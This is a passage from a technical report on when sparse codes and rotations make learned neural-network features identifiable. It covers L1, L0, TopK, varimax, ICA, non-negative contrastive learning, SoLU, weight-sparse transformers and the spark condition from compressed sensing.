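If two features are independent and each is active with probability $p$, then both are active in a share $q=p^2/(2p-p^2)=p/(2-p)$ of the inputs where at least one is. The threshold becomes $p<2-\sqrt2$, so L1 favors the true axes when each feature is active less than about 59% of the time. This is a weak condition for two features, but it is a best case because the calculation allows only rotations.

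The decoder of a sparse autoencoder can tilt each atom separately. Suppose the first atom is tilted by a small angle $\phi$ towards the second, with its length kept at 1. An input with only the first feature then has coefficients $1/\cos\phi$ on the first atom and $-\tan\phi$ on the second, so its L1 rises by about $\phi$. An input with both features has coefficients $1/\cos\phi$ and $1-\tan\phi$, so its L1 falls by about $\phi$. If each feature occurs alone equally often, inputs with only the first feature have a share of $(1-q)/2$ and inputs with both have a share of $q$. Tilting therefore lowers the average L1 when $q$ exceeds one third, which for independent features means that $p$ exceeds one half.

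Even where the true axes have the lower score, a search may not find them. If only rotations are allowed, both ends of the curve are local minima whenever $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. At $q=0.2$ the true axes score 1.2, but a search starting from 45 degrees has to climb from 1.414 to 1.442 before it can descend towards them. At $q=0.5$ the wrong axes have the lower score, but a search that starts on the true axes will stay there.

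### L0, non-negativity and TopK on the same data

Counting non-zero entries (L0) favours the true axes up to a slightly higher threshold than L1 does. The mean L0 is $1+q$ on the true axes, $2-q$ at 45 degrees and 2 at every angle in between, so the true axes have the lowest mean if $q<1/2$, or $p<2/3$ for independent features. But because the mean is constant between the two ends, an optimiser has no gradient to follow there, which is one reason to use L1 as a substitute.

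Non-negativity rules out many more rotations. As soon as $t$ exceeds zero, the input $(0,1)$ acquires a negative entry. If each feature sometimes occurs without the other, non-negativity rules out every rotation except a swap of the two axes, however large $q$ is. If the features always occur together, the data consist of copies of $(1,1)$, and any rotation of up to 45 degrees in either direction is allowed.

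The constraint is no longer this strict if the atoms need not be perpendicular. Spreading the two atoms to slightly more than 90 degrees apart keeps every code non-negative, because each true direction then lies between them. Non-negativity alone therefore cannot determine the feature directions, and SAEs combine it with a sparsity constraint.

TopK depends on matching $k$ to the number of active features. With $k=2$ in this example, the code keeps both coordinates and every orientation reconstructs perfectly, so TopK imposes no constraint at all. With $k=1$ and perpendicular atoms, the squared error comes from the discarded coordinate:

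$$(1-q)\sin^2 t+q(\cos t-\sin t)^2.$$

This is smallest where $\tan 2t=2q/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at $t=0$ only if $q=0$. For independent features the condition simplifies to $\tan 2t=p/(1-p)$. The best axes are about 3 degrees off when each feature is active 10% of the time, and 7 degrees off at 20%. TopK gives a known sparsity level, but it assumes that one value of $k$ suits all inputs. When an input has more than $k$ active features, the fit can distort the axes. A later section examines whether L1 and TopK runs agree on real activations.

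None of these constraints determines the order of the features, and their scale must be set by convention. Zhao notes that an atom can grow if its code entry shrinks in proportion. Under an L1 penalty, doubling every atom and halving every code entry therefore halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents this.

### Varimax and simple structure

Psychologists were choosing rotations by sparsity decades before sparse coding. Louis Thurstone, one of the founders of factor analysis, argued that a meaningful set of factors should have "simple structure", in which most test scores depend on only a few factors. He looked for it by plotting pairs of factors and rotating until the streaks of points lay along the axes. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which automates the search. Given an $n\times k$ matrix $U$ with orthonormal columns, such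 as the output of principal component analysis, varimax finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that maximises

$$v(R)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}[UR]_{i\ell}^4-\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}[UR]_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right].$$

This is the variance of the squared entries in each column, summed over columns. The columns of $UR$ are also orthonormal, so the squares in each column sum to one for any rotation $R$. The second term is therefore constant, and only the sum of fourth powers depends on $R$. That sum is largest when a few entries are large and the rest are near zero.

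Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian. Statistics textbooks repeat this result, yet they also recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, resolve this conflict by dropping the Gaussian assumption. They prove that if the factors are independent and leptokurtic, meaning their kurtosis exceeds the Gaussian value of 3, then with unlimited data varimax recovers each factor up to order and sign.

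Rohe and Zeng show that any variable sparse enough to equal zero more than five sixths of the time is leptokurtic. When Thurstone looked for streaks, he was therefore informally checking for leptokurtosis, the condition that makes the rotation identifiable. Rohe and Zeng's example uses 300,000 *New York Times* articles and records which of 102,660 words each one contains. Plots of the principal components show streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotates the streaks to align with them.

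The bound matters in the two-feature example. An on/off feature that is active with probability $p$ has excess kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p))-6$. This is positive only if $p$ is below 21% or above 79%. For two independent features, centred and scaled to unit variance, with excess kurtoses $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, rotation by $t$ changes their sum to

$$(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)(\cos^4t+\sin^4t).$$

The varimax criterion is highest on the true axes if the sum of the two features' excess kurtoses, $\kappa_1+\kappa_2$, is positive, and at 45 degrees to them if it is negative. When each feature is active 40% of the time, its excess kurtosis is about $-1.8$, so varimax gives the 45-degree orientation. Minimizing the L1 norm of the original, uncentred codes would still give the true axes.

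High kurtosis can also come from outliers rather than sparse features, because fourth powers give outliers enormous weight. Before rotating the newspaper data, Rohe and Zeng discarded 12 of the 50 leading components because each was concentrated on relatively few articles. Outliers could also be a problem for transformer activations, since Elhage and colleagues measured outlier coordinates there.

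A guarantee for unlimited data also doesn't establish how varimax performs with many features. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions on the sample size under which varimax works or fails when the excess kurtosis shrinks towards zero or the number of factors grows. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) keeps the assumption of independent leptokurtic factors but finds the rows of the rotation one at a time. These questions will probably matter to anyone applying varimax to a layer with thousands of dimensions.

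### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) models the observed vector as a linear mixture of statistically independent sources. It usually begins by whitening the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1 and leaves only a rotation unknown. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent, or as far from Gaussian, as possible. Mixing independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the original sources.

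Kurtosis is one way to measure the distance from a Gaussian. If ICA maximises the sum of *squared* excess kurtoses, two sources give

$$(\kappa_1\cos^4t+\kappa_2\sin^4t)^2+(\kappa_1\sin^4t+\kappa_2\cos^4t)^2.$$

Between 0 and 45 degrees, this is largest at $t=0$ whenever at least one of $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ is non-zero. Squaring removes varimax's problem with negative kurtosis, so features active 40% of the time cause no trouble. An on/off feature has zero excess kurtosis only when it is active 21% or 79% of the time. ICA then needs another measure to detect that the feature is not Gaussian.

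The formula also shows why ICA can handle one Gaussian source. With $\kappa_2=0$, the formula reduces to $\kappa_1^2(\cos^8t+\sin^8t)$, which still peaks at the true axes. Once ICA has found every other source, the Gaussian one is the only direction left. With two Gaussian sources, both kurtoses are zero, so the expression is zero at every angle. No other measure could identify the axes either, because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged.

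For neural representations, independence is a more doubtful assumption than non-Gaussianity. Features such as "the text is in French" and "the text mentions Paris" plausibly occur together more often than by chance, and some features imply others. Whitening makes the recovered coordinates uncorrelated even if the true features are correlated, so it can distort the features' directions before the search for a rotation begins. Standard ICA and varimax after principal component analysis both return at most as many features as there are dimensions. Neither can fully undo superposition, which is why researchers use overcomplete sparse coding instead.

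The table compares the constraints on two independent on/off features with perpendicular atoms of length 1, allowing only rotations. "Activity" is the share of inputs on which each feature is active.

| Constraint | Activity at which the true axes win | Main assumption | Freedom left besides order and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below 59% | Features seldom occur together | Sign; tilted atoms if co-occurrence is common |
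| L0 | Below 67% | Inactive features are exactly zero | Sign |
| TopK with $k=1$ | None; the tilt grows with activity | Every input has about $k$ active features | All rotations if $k$ equals the number of dimensions |
| Non-negativity | Below 100% | Each feature sometimes occurs alone | Atoms spread further apart |
| Varimax | Below 21% or above 79% | Independent, leptokurtic features | Sign |
| ICA | Any, apart from 0% and 100% | Independent features, at most one Gaussian | Sign |

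### A bias in the classical rotations

Even when varimax finds roughly the right axes, it can miss them by a small amount that more data will not remove. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for a broad class of older rotation methods in *Beyond Vintage Rotation*. They study the loading matrix, which corresponds to the dictionary here. Each row describes one observed variable (a neuron, in a network) and each column describes one factor. For any criterion that is smooth and treats positive and negative entries alike, they show that some sparse loading matrices are not even a local optimum, so the method moves away from the correct answer when it starts there.

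This happens because smooth symmetric functions have zero slope at zero. A slight rotation turns the zeros of the true matrix into small numbers, but to first order this does not change the function's value at those entries. The non-zero entries therefore determine the direction of the rotation, and their effects cancel only in special cases.

A matrix with seven rows shows the effect. Three rows are $(1,0)$, three are $(0,1)$ and one is the mixed row $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Varimax rotates the axes by about 1.25 degrees towards the mixed row, so entries that should be 0 come out at about 0.02 in absolute value, even though the example has no noise. Repeating every row a thousand times does not change the tilt, because varimax averages over rows.

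The L1 penalty behaves differently because it has a sharp point at zero. Rotating this matrix by a small angle $\theta$ adds about $|\theta|$ to the penalty for each of the six zeros, whereas the mixed row's penalty changes by only $0.2|\theta|$, so the true axes are a strict local minimum. But L1 has its own bias when the factors may be correlated and the axes can tilt separately. Cui and colleagues construct a case with three equal groups of pure rows, one group per factor, plus rows of the form $(1,1,x)$ with $x$ drawn from a Gaussian. If the mixed rows outnumber one pure group, minimizing L1 leads away from the true matrix, for the same reason as in the tilted-atom calculation, where inputs with both features outweighed inputs with only one.

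The true axes still stand out geometrically in this case. Cui and colleagues define the right axes as those along which pure rows outnumber the mixed rows near any other single direction. Since $x$ varies, the mixed rows point in many directions, and too few lie near any one of them to outnumber the pure rows. L1, however, counts all the mixed rows together. The proposed remedy is a folded concave penalty, which rises steeply from zero and becomes flat beyond a threshold. A small rotation then leaves the penalty on large entries unchanged, and the true matrix becomes a strict local minimum. The guarantee requires every non-zero entry to exceed the threshold by some margin, and it is only local, so the method also needs a good starting point.

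In simulations with five factors and between 1,000 and 3,000 subjects and variables, 95% confidence intervals around the varimax estimates contained the true values less than 95% of the time at every size. The new method's coverage was close to 95%. Subtracting the bias from the varimax estimates, which is possible only when the true matrix is known, also brought their coverage close to 95%, so the low coverage came from the bias and not from underestimating the noise.

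Cui and colleagues stress that varimax still gives accurate point estimates. A tilt of a degree or so would rarely change the name an analyst gives to a feature, but it would undermine a claim that a particular neuron has exactly zero weight in that feature. Mixed rows are common in practice. In a personality questionnaire that Cui and colleagues analysed, the item "Like to begin new things" belongs to the Openness scale but depended strongly on Conscientiousness.

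The theory also applies to sparse codes if the two matrices swap roles. Cui and colleagues show that, for independent code entries, the correct axes can be identified with high probability if each entry is zero more than half the time and the non-zero values are bounded and not arbitrarily close to zero. With two features, L1 began to tilt the atoms at the same 50% limit.

### Rotating the activations

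Whichever sparsity penalty the analyst chooses for the codes, it does not refer to the network's neurons. Consider the usual objective for sparse coding, with atoms of length 1:

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\|x_i-Dz_i\|^2+\lambda\|z_i\|_1\right).$$

Rotating every activation by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns the best dictionary $D$ into $QD$ and leaves the codes $z_i$ unchanged, because $\|Qx_i-(QD)z_i\|=\|x_i-Dz_i\|$ and the atoms of $QD$ still have length 1. This property, called equivariance, holds for L0, TopK and non-negativity too, because they also act only on the codes.

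An SAE has the same symmetry if its encoder matrix $W$ becomes $WQ^\top$ and its decoder bias rotates along with the atoms. Training can break the symmetry slightly because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates. Two runs on rotated copies of the same data may therefore end in different local minima, even though the objective is unchanged when the data and parameters rotate together.

Sparse coding therefore does not restore the neuron axes. To get features that line up with neurons, one has to penalise the dictionary itself, as in Thurstone's simple structure, which requires few non-zero loadings in each row, or impose the constraint while the network trains.

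The symmetry covers only rotations. Stretching the activations along some directions changes which reconstruction errors add most to the loss, and it also changes the lengths of the atoms, so an SAE trained on whitened activations can find a different dictionary from one trained on the raw activations.

### What rotation invariance costs a learner

Supervised learning provides a separate argument for breaking the symmetry. Suppose a label depends on one of $d$ input coordinates. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating the training inputs and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged. Such a learner cannot benefit from the relevant direction being a coordinate axis, because it would do equally well if the label depended on any other direction.

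Ng proved a lower bound of this kind for classification in 2004. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) summarize it and later versions for regression as showing that after $k$ of $d$ orthogonal examples, a rotation-invariant learner still has an error of at least $1-k/d$. Rotation-invariant learners include any network with a fully connected first layer, trained by gradient descent from a rotationally symmetric random start. That layer depends on an input only through dot products with its weights, and rotating all the inputs makes the weights rotate with them throughout training.

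The older bound becomes empty once there are as many examples as dimensions. Warmuth and colleagues show that noise in the labels brings the disadvantage back. Since a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem, it can do no better than the best possible learner facing a version rotated at random. In their regression problem, each of $d$ orthogonal inputs appears $m$ times and the labels carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected error is then at least

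$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m},$$

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

With $d=1{,}000$, $m=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the learner has 10,000 examples and the bound is about 0.09. Ordinary least squares, which is rotation-invariant, has an expected error of $\sigma^2/m=0.1$. Keeping only the largest of its 1,000 coefficients and setting the rest to zero reduces the error to about 0.0001. The noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the true coefficient is 1, so this rule almost certainly keeps the right one.

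Warmuth and colleagues obtain a similar advantage without an explicit selection step. They replace each weight $w_i$ with a product $u_iv_i$ and run gradient descent on the two factors. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, so weights that are already large grow faster. Breaking rotation invariance is not enough to gain this advantage. Adam also breaks it, but in their analysis its path curves away from sparse solutions and it learns the noise before the signal.

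Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extend the result to classification with more examples than dimensions. In their model, the probability of a positive label depends on $s$ of $d$ Gaussian inputs through a logistic function. If the learner is trained on the probabilities themselves, minimising the loss recovers the true weights exactly, with or without rotation invariance. If it is trained on yes-or-no labels drawn from those probabilities, the random draw adds noise. Any rotation-invariant learner then has excess loss of at least order $(d-1)/n$ for $n$ examples, while gradient descent with the weights written as products $u_iv_i$ achieves order $s\log d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $s=5$, the first expression is about 29 times the second, ignoring unknown constants.

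These theorems assume that the distribution of inputs is rotationally symmetric, as in the Gaussian cloud, so only the labels or the design of the learner can supply the right axes. They don't imply that sparse coding is inefficient because it is equivariant, since activations made of sparse features do contain information about the axes. An analyst could learn a dictionary from unlabelled activations and then fit an L1-penalised classifier to the codes. Rotating the activations would leave the codes and predictions unchanged, so the whole procedure is rotation-invariant. If the dictionary is right and the label depends on few features, the procedure can still need as few samples as a sparse learner, because it learned the axes from the activations.

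## Imposing sparsity while the network trains

A dictionary fitted to a finished network has to accept the feature directions that training produced. A constraint that acts during training can change those directions, so features may end up on individual neurons, where reading them takes no dictionary. The network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Omega,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint and $\Omega$ measures how dense some part of the network is. That part can be the activations or the weights. It can also be the output heads, which turn a shared representation into answers to particular tasks, or the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.

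| Where the constraint acts | Typical term $\Omega$ | Freedom it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Activations $x$ | $\sum_i \lvert x_i\rvert$, or the requirement $x_i\ge 0$ | Rotating the layer |
| Task heads $W^{(t)}$ | $\sum_t\sum_j \lVert W^{(t)}_{:j}\rVert$, the lengths of the heads' columns | Any invertible map that the heads could undo |
| Weights $W$ | L0 of each matrix, as a hard limit | Rotating the residual stream |
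| Jacobian $J$ | $\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$ | Rotating a layer's inputs and outputs |

The three sums, like an L1 penalty on codes, can be reduced by rescaling without making anything sparser. These methods therefore need some normalisation, much as dictionary learning fixes the length of its atoms.

### Non-negative contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder $f$ without labels. It makes altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, and trains $f$ to give copies of the same image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. One version of the loss is

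$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s)\cdot f(s^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)\cdot f(s^-))^2\big],$$

where $s^+$ is another copy of the same image as $s$, and $s^-$ is an independently drawn copy. Only inner products appear, so the loss leaves the rotation of the features undetermined. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, remove this freedom by putting a ReLU at the end of the encoder, which forces every coordinate to be zero or positive.

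They prove that the optimal features are then unique up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that images belong to hidden classes, that two copies of an image are independent draws from one class, and that the encoder has as many coordinates as there are classes. It also requires each class to have at least one image that belongs to no other class. The optimal coordinate for class $c$ is then $P(c\mid s)/\sqrt{P(c)}$, a rescaled probability of the class given the image $s$.

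The proof of uniqueness uses a matrix $F$ whose rows are the vectors $f(s)$, each multiplied by $\sqrt{P(s)}$. The loss equals $\|A-FF^\top\|^2$ plus a constant, where $A$ records how often each pair of copies comes from the same image. At the optimum $FF^\top=A$, so any other solution has the form $FR$ for an orthogonal $R$. An image that belongs only to class $c$ has a single positive entry in its row of $F$, so its row of $FR$ is a positive multiple of row $c$ of $R$. Since $FR$ must be non-negative, $R$ has no negative entries. The rows of $R$ are also perpendicular, so no two of them can be non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and $R$ only reorders the coordinates.

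In the earlier two-feature example, non-negativity did not determine the directions because the atoms could spread apart. That cannot happen here because the loss already sets every angle between the vectors.

The theorem covers a narrower kind of feature than this report's running examples, though. Class probabilities sum to one, so a picture of a dog with a ball cannot belong fully to both "dog" and "ball". Wang and colleagues call the requirement of one unambiguous image per class mild, which seems fair for fine-grained categories. But a property such as "has fur" would not meet the requirement if it never occurred without some other feature.

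Wang and colleagues compared a standard contrastive method with its non-negative version on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. About 90% of the non-negative coordinates were zero on a given image, while the standard ones were almost never zero. They also estimated how much information about the image each coordinate carries that the others lack. The non-negative version raised this score from 0.88 to 7.43 for the best coordinate and from 0.69 to 3.87 on average for the best hundred, but only from 0.47 to 0.48 over all coordinates.

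Deleting coordinates tests the axes more directly. A linear classifier reached 66.8% accuracy on all 2,048 ordinary coordinates and 66.2% on a random 512, so the coordinates were nearly interchangeable. On the non-negative features, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 64.3% with a random 512 but stayed at 68.9% with the 512 that had the highest average activation. The information had therefore become concentrated on particular axes. Part of the reason may be that many of the other coordinates rarely activated, which Wang and colleagues also observed. In one of their networks, 86 of 512 coordinates were inactive on every sample.

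There was no loss of accuracy to set against these gains. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 79.2% with the constraint and 77.3% without it.

### Sparse heads for many tasks

Supervised training can leave a representation undetermined up to any invertible linear map $Q$, since the output head can undo the map. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, narrow this to order and scale by training one representation for many tasks and requiring each task's head to use few coordinates. Training has two levels:

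$$\min_f \sum_t \ell_t\big(\hat W^{(t)}f\big),\qquad \hat W^{(t)}=\arg\min_W\ \ell_t(Wf)+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W_{:j}\rVert .$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss on task $t$. The inner problem fits a sparse head for each task, and the outer problem adjusts the representation so that the sparse heads predict well. If the column $W_{:j}$ is all zeros, the task's head does not use coordinate $j$.

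Suppose some tasks depend only on the first of two features and others only on the second. After a change of representation by $Q$, the head for a first-feature task becomes a multiple of the first row of $Q^{-1}$. It still uses only one coordinate if and only if that row has a single non-zero entry. The second-feature tasks require the same of the second row. The only changes that keep every head this sparse are therefore reordering and rescaling the coordinates, which rules out both rotations and tilting one axis towards the other.

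With more features, the tasks must be diverse in a specific sense. Let $S$ be the set of features that a task uses. For every feature $j$, the tasks that do not use $j$ must between them use all the others:

$$\bigcup_{S\,\not\ni\, j}S=\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}.$$

Tasks that depend on colour and size, size and position, and colour and position satisfy this condition. If the only tasks are "colour and size" and "position", no task uses size without colour, so the representation can mix the two freely without making any head denser. Tasks that use the same features must also weight them differently. If every task that used colour and size weighted them equally, a single coordinate for their sum could replace both in those tasks.

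Unlike most results in this report, this one does not require the features to be sparse or independent. For example, every object has a size, so a size feature is never absent and a sparse code would describe it badly, but many questions about a picture don't depend on size. The theorem assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that the analyst knows how many features each task needs, or at least the average. It also gives each feature its own coordinate, so it does not cover superposition.

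Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on regression tasks generated from synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, where the true factors are known. With a suitable $\lambda$, the sparse heads recovered the factors well even when the factors were strongly correlated. Replacing the sparsity penalty with an L2 penalty and then running ICA worked much less well under strong correlation, as expected, since ICA assumes independent factors. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder when the factors are unknown, because $f$ and $Qf$ give the same accuracy on held-out data. On *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark for learning categories from a few photographs, heads with about 30% sparsity matched the accuracy of dense ones. That experiment had no true factors to compare with, so it tests whether sparsity reduces accuracy but not whether the method found the right axes.

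### Softmax Linear Units

In language models, the early attempts at training for interpretable neurons changed the activation function and left the loss alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the hidden layers of a transformer with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax turns the entries of $x$ into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest entries. The vector $(4,0,0,0)$ becomes about $(3.8,0,0,0)$. The vector $(2,2,2,2)$ has the same length but becomes $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, whose length is 1. A feature on one neuron passes almost intact, and the same feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its size. These hidden neurons already had a privileged basis, so the change strengthens an existing incentive to use it. It does nothing about rotations of the residual stream.

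On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after it restored baseline performance at sizes up to 50 billion parameters. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models and 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60.

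The layer normalisation added as a repair may have undone part of the benefit. It divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which enlarges the activations that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that features spread over many neurons were being "smuggled" through at low magnitude. One of them sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", and found that far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron and was not blind. If the result holds more widely, features not aligned with single neurons became harder to see than in an ordinary model, and someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that they had found every feature.

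Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the 60% figure as well. The evaluators saw only strong activations, and optimising for clean strong activations can leave the weak ones as mixed as before.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the network's connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also constrained the activations, but more mildly, keeping about a quarter of them at each point where a layer reads, writes or computes.

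Keeping the weights sparse rules out most rotations of the residual stream, because the compensating change to the weights would make them dense. After a typical rotation, a neuron that reads four of 2,048 residual coordinates would need to read all of them. Gao and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser, which is consistent with features moving towards the axes.

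They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple prediction tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and coordinates that still solved it with everything else frozen at its average value. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

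The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so tracing it without knowing the task looks feasible. The main components of a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested have 283 such connections, and the parts left out of its simplified description have another 1,217. This second circuit averages over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the count. As predicted, long lists caused errors in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

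The factor of 16 probably combines two effects of sparse training: aligning the computation with the network's own axes and making the computation itself simpler. The search removes individual neurons and residual coordinates, so a dense model whose computation was simple in some rotated basis would still appear to need a large circuit. The comparison is therefore good evidence of alignment but weaker evidence of simplification.

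In a July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for those places, then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, leave at most 25% to be recovered elsewhere, and apply to no more than half of the text. To be included in the strictest count, a rule also had to meet these criteria reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

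| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and data | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which Drori trained. In them, sparsity raised the rate about sixfold. But in each sparse model, at least 85% of the surviving weights still had no rule that passed. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

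Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this to graphics processors being built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. Widening a model while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits, but they had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

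### Penalising the Jacobian

A weight limit counts every connection, including those that make no difference on a given input. The Jacobian records only the dependencies that are active at that input. For a layer $y=W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$ it is

$$J=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_1x)\big)\,W_1,$$

so a neuron whose ReLU is off contributes nothing. An L1 penalty on $J$ favours axes in which each output depends on few inputs. If a layer doubles one feature and leaves another unchanged, then on the true axes $J$ has diagonal entries 2 and 1, with an L1 of 3. Rotating inputs and outputs by 45 degrees gives two entries of 1.5 and two of size 0.5, for a total of 4. An L2 penalty would be the same in both cases.

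The penalty cannot distinguish features that a layer treats alike. If the layer copies two features unchanged, $J$ is the identity on them, and it stays the identity when the same rotation is applied to inputs and outputs. This matters in transformers because the residual stream carries most of its content past each layer. Penalising only the layer's own contribution avoids the identity term, but the penalty still gives no information about features that the layer ignores.

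Gao and colleagues mention only one application of the penalty, by Farnik and co-workers (2025), who used it to train SAEs in which each feature depends on only a few others. In that work, the penalty selects the axes of a learned code and leaves the network's neurons unchanged.

### Costs, and when to accept them

Sparsity can also hurt predictions on new data. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* compares networks that learn their features with "lazy" ones, whose features stay close to their random starting values. The learned features were sparser, which helps when the answer depends strongly on a few directions in the input. It hurts when the answer is constant or varies smoothly along some directions, because a sparse set of neurons gives a less smooth function. The effect appeared in regression on artificial functions and in image classification. The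 sparsity arose from feature learning itself, without a penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence about deliberate constraints.

Lachapelle and colleagues give a more direct argument for sparse heads, but if a task needs many features, a sparse head cannot represent the right answer, even with more data. In their simulation, an L1 penalty clearly helped only when the representation already had the right axes, about 5% of the features mattered, and there were few training examples.

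A sparsity constraint can also lead a network to store information in ways the constraint does not measure. SoLU models may store some of it in low-magnitude activations. In the weight-sparse model that counts brackets, the size of a single residual coordinate represents several nesting depths, which a limit on the number of connections does not prevent. Gao and colleagues also report that concepts in their more complex circuits are still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less than in dense models.

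For someone already planning to train an encoder, a non-negative output layer takes almost no extra work and is worth trying if the features of interest resemble categories. Sparse heads suit projects with many labelled tasks that each depend on a few shared factors, particularly factors that are always present. Weight sparsity suits small models built for study, when a researcher wants to trace a computation down to single connections and can accept the extra training.

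Retraining a model under a sparsity constraint doesn't show which features the original model uses, because it produces a different network. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of a fixed dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. There are only two hand-picked examples so far, so an analyst who has to explain a finished model is better off fitting a dictionary to its activations.

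## When a sparse code is unique for a known dictionary

Suppose an analyst knows the correct overcomplete dictionary $D$ and needs only to find the code $z$ behind an activation $x=Dz$. Infinitely many codes produce the same activation, but compressed sensing gives conditions under which only one of them is sparse. Klindt and colleagues base the second step of their argument on compressed sensing.

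The theory comes from measurement problems, where $z$ is a signal with $N$ unknown entries, such as an image, and each of $M$ measurements is a sum of those entries weighted by one row of $D$. If at most $k$ entries are non-zero, there are only $k$ values and their positions to find, so $M$ measurements can be enough even when $M$ is smaller than $N$. An engineer can choose a $D$ for which this is true, usually by drawing its entries at random, but in a neural network training has already fixed $D$, so the conditions may not hold.

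### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If $2k$ is less than the spark, no activation has two different $k$-sparse codes. Suppose $Dz=Dz'$ for two different $k$-sparse codes. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ is non-zero with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. This gives a linearly dependent set of at most $2k$ atoms, which contradicts the assumption that $2k$ is less than the spark.

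The condition is also necessary. If some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation produces two different $k$-sparse codes for one activation.

For example, suppose a dictionary has three atoms in the plane, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. No two of them are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with one non-zero entry is therefore unique, because twice its number of non-zero entries is less than the spark, but a code with two is not. The activation $(2,1)$ has three two-entry codes: $(2,1,0)$, $(1,0,\sqrt2)$ and $(0,-1,2\sqrt2)$.

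Uniqueness among $k$-sparse codes also does not help identify the true code if that code has more than $k$ nonzero entries. For example, the activation $(1,1)$ has only one 1-sparse code, $(0,0,\sqrt2)$. If the first two features were both active with size 1, they would produce the same activation, but a search for the sparsest code would return the third feature.

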